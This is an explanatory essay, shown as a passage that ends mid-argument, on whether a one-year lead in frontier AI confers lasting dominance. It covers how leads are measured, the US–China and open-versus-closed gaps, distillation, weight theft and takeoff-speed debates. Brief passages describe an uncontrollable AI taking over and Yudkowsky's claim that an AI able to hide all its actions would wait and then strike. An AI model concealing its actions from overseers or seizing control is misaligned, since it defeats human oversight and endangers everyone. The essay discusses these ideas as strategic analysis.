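# Does a one-year lead in AI confer lasting control of the future, or only time to act?

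## What is a one-year lead in AI, and what would it mean to own the future?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them, and Chinese companies are the closest foreign followers. These systems already write software and carry out long research and office tasks with little supervision, and their makers expect them to do more and more of the work of improving AI. Companies and governments therefore care a great deal about who is ahead. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a company or country with a one-year lead might widen it until nobody could catch up. Or its rivals might have the same capabilities a year later, as has happened with most technologies.

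People often talk past each other on this question, because "a year ahead" and "owning the future" each cover several different things.

### A year of time and a gap in capability

A lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment, on some measure. If both developers progress faster each year, the lead can stay at twelve months for years while the gap grows.

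Nobody can measure a lead directly, because part of it lies in the future. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (open-weight models), separates two questions: how long the follower will take to reach today's best, and how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Only the second has an answer now. The two answers agree if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. A follower who copies will be quicker and one who is short of chips will be slower, so a measured lag of "seven months" is only a guess at how long catching up will take.

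One way to measure a one-year lead is by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both put the doubling time at about four months. If horizons double every *d* months, a year multiplies them by 2^(12/*d*), which is 8 when *d* = 4. If the follower's model completes two-hour tasks half the time, the leader's completes sixteen-hour tasks, or two working days of work, at the same rate.

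The result is sensitive to the doubling time, *d*. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and other fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares two-minute tasks in late 2023 with tasks of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a little over seven doublings in two years, a pace that multiplies task length by about 12 each year. With a doubling time of seven months, the yearly increase would be only a little over threefold.

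Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts frontier progress at about 15 points a year, so a one-year lead is about 15 points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher.

Converting between months and points is only approximate, though. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should be a gap of 5 points. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, where the trend would give less than 4. The gaps may be larger than the trend implies partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the leader stood at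 140 until four months ago, then released a model at 150, and the follower has now reached 142. The leader passed the follower's current level four months ago, so the lag is four months, but the gap is 8 points.

Both measures also leave out a good deal. A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to work that has to come out right 99 times in 100, and it is based largely on software tasks. METR (May 2026), the group that devised it, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models are now at about that level. Index points have no natural unit, so nobody knows whether 15 of them are worth a tenth more output or ten times more. Neither number reflects how many copies of a model its owner can afford to run, or how widely people use it. Both also depend on models that outsiders can test, so a company that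 keeps its best system in-house may be further ahead than either measure shows.

### Whose lead, and in what

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. McGuire and colleagues put American firms seven months ahead of Chinese ones. These findings are compatible because an American company can lose its lead to another American company without reducing the country's lead.

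What a leader can do with its lead depends on whether it is a company, a country or a coalition. A company can decide alone to delay a release, but it has no army. A country has an army, but several competing firms hold its lead, and its government may not be able to direct them. A coalition has more resources than a single country, but its members have to agree before it acts.

The meaning of a one-year lead also depends on what the leader is ahead in, since a country could be a year ahead in models and behind in using them. Jessica Brandt, one of the Council's six fellows, thinks "race" is the wrong word because the United States and China are competing at once over frontier models, adoption by their security services and international norms.

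A lead also differs from a moat, a barrier that keeps rivals from catching up even when they try. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described a large lead without a moat in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that within a few years American algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal them.

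### Four kinds of ownership

"Owning the future" can mean at least four things:

1. staying ahead in capability, year after year;
2. holding most of the world's income;
3. being able to coerce rivals;
4. fixing institutions for good.

Lasting control of the future is usually called lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes practically impossible to undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the extreme form of coercive power, technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" and the "robust military superiority" sought by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are other names for decisive strategic advantage.

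These four don't have to arrive together. Capability, for example, can come without power. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) imagines an AI whose copies together far outperform the rest of humanity. Even that AI could leave nobody with a strategic advantage, because different parties across society might control the copies. She regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies. A company that sells its best model to anyone is in roughly this position.

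Income doesn't guarantee coercive power either. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in the discussion under Grace's notes that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. And a monopoly on a terrible weapon need not last. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, but the United States did not gain permanent control over the Soviet Union in that time.

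A much stronger country can also fail to get its way. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all against far weaker opponents. Mateusz also describes outcomes between parity and domination, in which a country might be sure to win a major war but only with heavy losses, or might merely bargain from a better position. People who talk about "winning" the AI race seldom say which of these outcomes they mean.

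Lock-in may not require a lead. Situational Awareness describes a dictator whose police and army are perfectly obedient robots, which would remove the risk of coups and popular revolts. Such a ruler could make his rule permanent at home with systems a year behind the best, provided that nobody stronger intervened. None of the human competitors would own the future if the leader built an AI that it could not control and the AI took over.

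### The case for permanence

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a single project could come to dictate the future. As Grace summarises his argument, a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its capability gets far enough ahead of everyone else's. Historically, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A fast takeoff can turn a lead of that size into an extraordinary gap in capability. Takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. If progress accelerates during the climb, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

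As with time horizons, the size of a one-year lead depends on how fast capability doubles. The lead is worth a factor of 2 if capability doubles every year and a factor of 4,096 if it doubles every month. This assumes that the lead stays at a year as progress speeds up, and a good part of the dispute is about whether it would. Bostrom thinks that people who gained a decisive strategic advantage might hesitate to use it to create a singleton, one decision-making body powerful enough to settle every major problem of global coordination, and that a superintelligence would be less likely to hesitate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that even fairly gradual progress could give one project such an advantage.

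Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. He argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make decades of progress in military technology in a few years. He compares the result with the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. He also argues that robot factories would raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf the follower's within a decade.

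By his own numbers, one year is at the weak end of his range. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a one-year lead would be worth a little over ten years of technology, about half of the Gulf War margin or less. Matching that margin would take a lead of two or three years. He says a lead of months could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

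### The case for erosion

In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano observes that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its small size. The group usually sells or leases the technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Where war makes selling dangerous, groups form coalitions and share technology until only a few factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner therefore has to explain why AI would be different from most technologies.

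Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to $10 trillion, which he called a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that a project need not outgrow the whole economy if it can beat the armed forces, or steal. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war.

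The multiplier is also out of date. McGuire and colleagues cite a projection that American cloud providers will spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. An actor that controls $100 billion needs a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. The argument from size applies best to a lone company, and much less well to a country or alliance that already holds a large share of the world's AI resources.

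Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years in AI research, gives a reason to expect no sudden jump. In that time he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, no single secret will put one project far ahead, and the many people working on the details elsewhere will keep pace.

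In his later essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano makes the testable forecast that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He reasons that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will affect growth and military power almost as much. He therefore expects rivals to have very good systems by the time anyone builds the incredibly intelligent one.

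Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that nearly the same technology need not have nearly the same impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions would wait, while one that could hide all of them would strike. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI.

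The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably yield a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### A lead as a buffer

A lead can also be thought of as a limited supply of time. Aschenbrenner holds both views. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead lets its holder "cash in" parts of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large fraction of computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. A two-month lead would leave no margin for either, while a two-year lead might leave plenty.

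If a leader with a twelve-month lead pauses capability work for six months while the follower keeps its pace, six months of lead remain. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's advantage in task length falls from a factor of 8 to a little under 3. The pause makes sense if what the leader gains from those six months is worth more than the advantage it gives up, even if the remaining lead doesn't last.

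A lead provides time for caution only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Aschenbrenner doubts that an early arms-control treaty would hold, because each side would believe that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. A leader who believes this has a strong reason not to give up six months for caution, however useful those months would be.

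## How long are leads in AI in 2026, and what closes them?

A one-year lead would be longer than almost any that researchers measured in 2026. The newest estimates put American companies six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, closed models four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones, and the best company only weeks ahead of the next. But the estimates rest on different tests, and within a few months of each other, some observers declared that the American lead was over while others found that it was growing.

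### The United States and China

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, puts the US lead over China at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). He also says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power for AI as China. He doesn't explain how he got either number.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, does explain its method. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

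p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task. The eight-month figure comes from V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

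The gap varied widely by subject. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model would have been only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

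CAISI also found that the gap was widening, but that finding has less support. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, showed the gap holding fairly steady, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is in line with other work. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

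Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seems to contradict all this, but the small gap it reports can still amount to months of progress. Business Today quotes the Index's finding that the performance gap between the countries "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by just 2.7% in March 2026. The best model on Epoch AI's index scored about 158 that month, so a model 2.7% below it would have scored about 4 points less. At Epoch's latest rate of 14 points a year, that is between three and four months of progress. This is only an illustration, since a percentage means something different on every scale.

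Claims that China had caught up peaked in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington* that the American lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in late 2022, had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

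According to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models. A follower looks closest to the leader when it releases a model and then falls back until its next release, so a fair estimate of the lead has to average over the whole cycle.

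### Closed and open-weight models

Most of the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so the lag of open models behind the frontier partly reflects the lag of Chinese models. It matters separately because once an open model matches the best models of last winter, every government and company with enough hardware can run a model that good.

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 is an average over a cycle of the kind just described. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. They redrew the benchmark scores at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the leading model as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of these trials.

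That test is lenient. When the researchers required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months of progress at 14 points a year is 7 points, close to the 8-point gap Epoch measured. Much of the mismatch between "four months" and "8 points" therefore comes from the lenient test.

The UK AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the results in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break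 into through a long series of steps.

Kimi K3 did much worse on this harder kind of test than its place in the general rankings would suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a simulated corporate attack of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The results cover only hacking, and the institutes called them preliminary.

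Epoch AI's later figures for particular skills are also above four months. *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking, a figure published in October 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, based on a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### The leading companies

Leads between companies are far shorter. Even the seven-week median stay at the top of Epoch's index overstates the stability in one respect, because some models took first place by tiny margins. ProPakistani reported that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, a gap equal to less than a month of progress. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro had been 156 to 167, so the lead may not have changed hands.

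Epoch's count of 17 changes overstates how often one laboratory overtakes another, because it includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories, which is still several a year.

Users' votes also often show little difference between the top models. Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, has collected more than 3.5 million votes. The Japanese bank MUFG notes in its summary, *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), that the margins between first and tenth place are often too small to be statistically meaningful.

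### Why the figures conflict

Some of the conflict comes from mixing up the gap in scores with the gap in time. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 at the time. Optimists about open models can therefore correctly cite a 3.4-month lag, while pessimists can correctly cite a nine-point gap.

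The choice of tests matters more. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and followers have a strong reason to do so. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Similarly, CAISI's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind on the developer's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's own. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company may get a worse version of it.

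Leads also tend to look shorter than they are because some models are unreleased. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were already using the model by then to find and fix flaws, before any public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. A leader can therefore use its lead before outsiders can measure it. Followers may also hold models back, but they have more to gain from showing that they have caught up.

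Finally, the lead depends on what people want the model to do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users, but cheaper models are good enough for most corporate work. In routine office work, an eight-month lead may be worth almost nothing. The hardest and longest tasks matter most in breaking into a defended network or improving AI itself, and the measured gaps tend to be larger on tasks like these. A company concerned with profits and a government concerned with security can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much the same lead matters.

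### Ideas and people

A follower rarely has to repeat everything the leader did. The easiest help to get is research that the leader or others have published. Kyle Dotterrer, an army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists some of the main ideas behind today's models: the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use; chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps; and training on human ratings of answers. Researchers published all three, so anyone could use them.

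Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can keep enriched uranium from others. He thinks nobody can guard AI chips in the same way, since companies sell them all over the world. This overstates the difference a little, because Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are therefore harder to get than the ideas behind the technology.

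Secrecy slows the spread of ideas, and the leading laboratories publish much less than they used to. But a company that sells a product cannot hide that it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the method, and other Chinese companies soon built on it. A developer that knows an approach works can put all its compute into it, while the pioneer had to divide its compute among several approaches.

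Knowing that something is possible isn't always enough to close a lead quickly. Every AI company knew from March 2023 that a model as good as GPT-4 could exist, but the first competitor to beat it needed about a year.

Employees carry the knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings made training stable. American laboratories hire from one another constantly, so a secret is unlikely to stay inside one company for long. High pay and the difficulty of moving a whole team slow this movement between companies.

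The movement of researchers between countries can favour the leader. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States, where they find higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. But China is becoming less dependent on their return. Dotterrer cites an analysis of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which found that nearly all of its roughly 200 authors were educated at Chinese universities and almost half had studied nowhere else. By another count he cites, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%.

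### Copying the model itself

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets part of the capability cheaply because it doesn't have to repeat the trial and error that taught the leader's model to answer well.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues that distillation helps most in the last and most expensive stretch, from a strong basic model to one near the frontier. It says each American advance gives Chinese companies a new model to distill, but it doesn't think distillation explains all of their models' success, because these companies also have excellent researchers and substantial compute.

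The extent of distillation by Chinese developers is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026), published on the opinion site PJ Media. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing rejected the charge and said many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the allegations are contested. Neither side has established how many months distillation saves a developer that is trying to catch up.

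The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weakness at hacking as support for the allegations that it was copied from American models. American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, and a copy would plausibly be weakest where the original refuses to answer. But this is weak evidence, because a company that was short of compute and concentrated on popular coding tests could also produce a model that is worse at hacking.

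Leaders can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting who gets access and hiding a model's reasoning. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes how American companies also want Washington to act. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. A follower also can't distill a model it has no access to. Distillation can bring a follower close behind the latest release, but it doesn't help with what the leader keeps in-house and can't by itself put the follower in front.

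Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would close a lead even faster. Weights are just a large file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single hard drive. A thief with enough chips could run the stolen model immediately, eliminating the lead for that model.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023 is a mild example of what such leaks can do. Within weeks, Dotterrer writes, outside developers had made versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller machines or handled images. A Google engineer concluded in an internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." But LLaMA was well short of the frontier, and GPT-4 stayed in first place for most of another year.

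Good security is the obvious defence against theft, but Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories lacked it. A model's weights don't contain the training data, the code or the experience of the staff, so someone who steals this year's model still has to build next year's or steal that too.

### Cheaper training and scarce chips

Even without copying anything, a follower needs less compute each year to match the leader's past performance. Dotterrer puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, so a given level of performance takes about a third of the compute a year later. Two models in Epoch AI's data fit that rate well. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and it scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many, and scores 133. At threefold a year,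 the compute needed should fall by a factor of nearly seven over those 21 months.

Part of the gain comes from better designs. Kimi K3 contains 896 specialised sub-networks but saves computation by using only 16 of them for each request. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports Moonshot's claim that its latest changes convert compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation did. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much improvement now comes from training an existing model further or letting it compute for longer before it answers. He thinks this is one reason the open models are only three to six months behind.

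Efficiency gains make training cheaper for the leader too, and it can spend the savings on a better model. They therefore help followers reach the old frontier but not pass the new one, which takes compute that followers have little of. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with less compute is limited to smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

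A rough calculation shows how a sevenfold advantage in compute can coexist with a lead of less than a year. Suppose that the leader has seven times the follower's compute, as Wang estimates, that efficiency triples each year, and that training compute grows fivefold each year, the rate Globaia gives. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 a year and reaches the leader's present level after ln 7/ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, or just under nine months, which is at the top of Wang's range. If training compute grew only threefold a year, the lag would be more than ten months. These results shouldn't be taken too seriously, because national totals aren't training budgets and nobody knows whether Chinese compute grows fivefold a year.

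Chinese companies try to make up for the chip shortage by renting or smuggling chips. Rented chips work as well as owned ones until the owner cuts off access, and smuggled chips are expensive and hard to get in bulk. Wang thinks the compute gap is still widening, because American laboratories get the newest hardware while Chinese ones face both American export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips. Domestic chips are at least usable. Gul (2026) recounts in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. LongCat became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter within a month, though price strongly affects popularity there.

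Gul's larger point is that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies. A leader might outlast any one follower that runs out of money or backs the wrong approach, but outlasting dozens is much harder, especially when they publish their models and learn from one another's.

### GPT-4's year in front

OpenAI held a lead of about a year with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The model stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. MUFG also dates the end of OpenAI's dominance in rankings by Arena's users to March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it.

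OpenAI had GPT-4 before the public did. In a discussion that ChinaTalk published after the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker said GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. That was about a year and a half before anyone released a better model. Anthropic must also have had Claude 3 Opus for a while before releasing it, so OpenAI's actual lead was probably between a year and 18 months. The same speaker said that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. Many people in the industry would have agreed, but a little over a year later the open model DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of GPT-4 with a fraction of the compute.

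OpenAI's rivals could catch up in several of the usual ways. They could buy access to GPT-4 and see what a model of its quality could do. They had the previous decade's published research. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, although they left before OpenAI built GPT-4. Investors who had seen ChatGPT succeed were willing to pay for the compute. OpenAI also could not use GPT-4 to do much of the work of building GPT-5. The case is therefore good evidence about a lead in a product but weaker evidence about a lead in automated AI research.

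OpenAI lost the capability lead and has since regained it several times, but only briefly. It kept its users throughout. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so most of the growth came after GPT-4 had lost first place. ChatGPT also remained the name the public associates with AI. A year in front was long enough for OpenAI to build a habit among users and a well-known brand, and both lasted after rivals' models scored slightly higher.

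The revenue lead was less secure. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $65 billion at the end of July ("Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says"). The same month The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion ("ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO"). By late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B"). These figures are unaudited, and the companies may count revenue differently. If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for a time in 2026 despite having a much smaller public following.

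The economist Brad DeLong draws a stronger conclusion from the shrinking gaps. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he argues that if the top model's edge over the rest has really fallen from 26% to 6%, models are becoming a commodity and the money will go to firms that apply them to their customers' own data. The percentages are shaky, because Epoch's scale has no natural zero. Customers were also still paying a great deal for the best models. If press reports are even roughly right, two companies that kept taking the lead from each other and from Google were each earning tens of billions of dollars a year, though neither had shut the other out.

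## Does faster progress lengthen or shorten a lead?

If AI makes research many times faster, a month could bring as much progress as a year does now. Even a lead of seven weeks or eight months, which sounds too short to decide much, might then matter a great deal. But it might also run out sooner, because the follower speeds up too. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the extra speed comes from the leader's own research or from progress that everyone shares.

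### Thirty years of lead in three

In 2019, Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He did so while accepting the claim of an opponent, Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had concluded that no single project could dominate such a world, because progress would be continuous and spread across many competitors.

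He starts with war, arguing that in the industrial age a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 equivalent to 400 Elo points, the chess rating gap at which the stronger player wins about 90% of the time. He admits he is no historian, and a German army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts.

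He then rescales the 30-year lead. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should have the same effect. If it is 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the objection that one project can't innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries, which it either publishes or hoards, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most discoveries, even though the other projects together make far more than it does.

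He also gives reasons to think the secrets would stay secret. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one project for a few years. He doubts that leaks and spying would become 10 to 100 times faster along with the research, because they depend on people and institutions. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

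In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and a one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through. He says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial age, but his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make them like five to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is 60 times faster, and a one-year lead only if it is 30 times faster. The leader also has to keep the whole year's lead while everything accelerates, and Kokotajlo later decided that he had been wrong about this.

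### Two cars on a ramp

In early 2021 he published a *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), in which he recommended against including his own essay in a review of posts from 2019. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. A project with 100 secret ideas is 90 ideas ahead of a project with 10, but its lead in clock time depends on how fast the second project can find another 90. If everyone innovates 10 times faster, the leader needs 10 times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

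He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a motorway ramp. If the first car enters three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the first car is still three seconds ahead when they reach the motorway. A project's lead behaves the same way if every project keeps all its ideas to itself and moves faster the more ideas it has.

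Suppose that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and supplying 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead under these conditions is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one was in the 20th century.

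He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough to dominate and that such leads were common, but he gave up the claim that a leader could easily keep one. Christiano had meanwhile agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could.

### What happens to a twelve-month lead

The same distinction applies to time horizons. When they double every four months, the 12-month lead is worth three doublings, or a factor of 8. Suppose automated research cuts the doubling time to one month.

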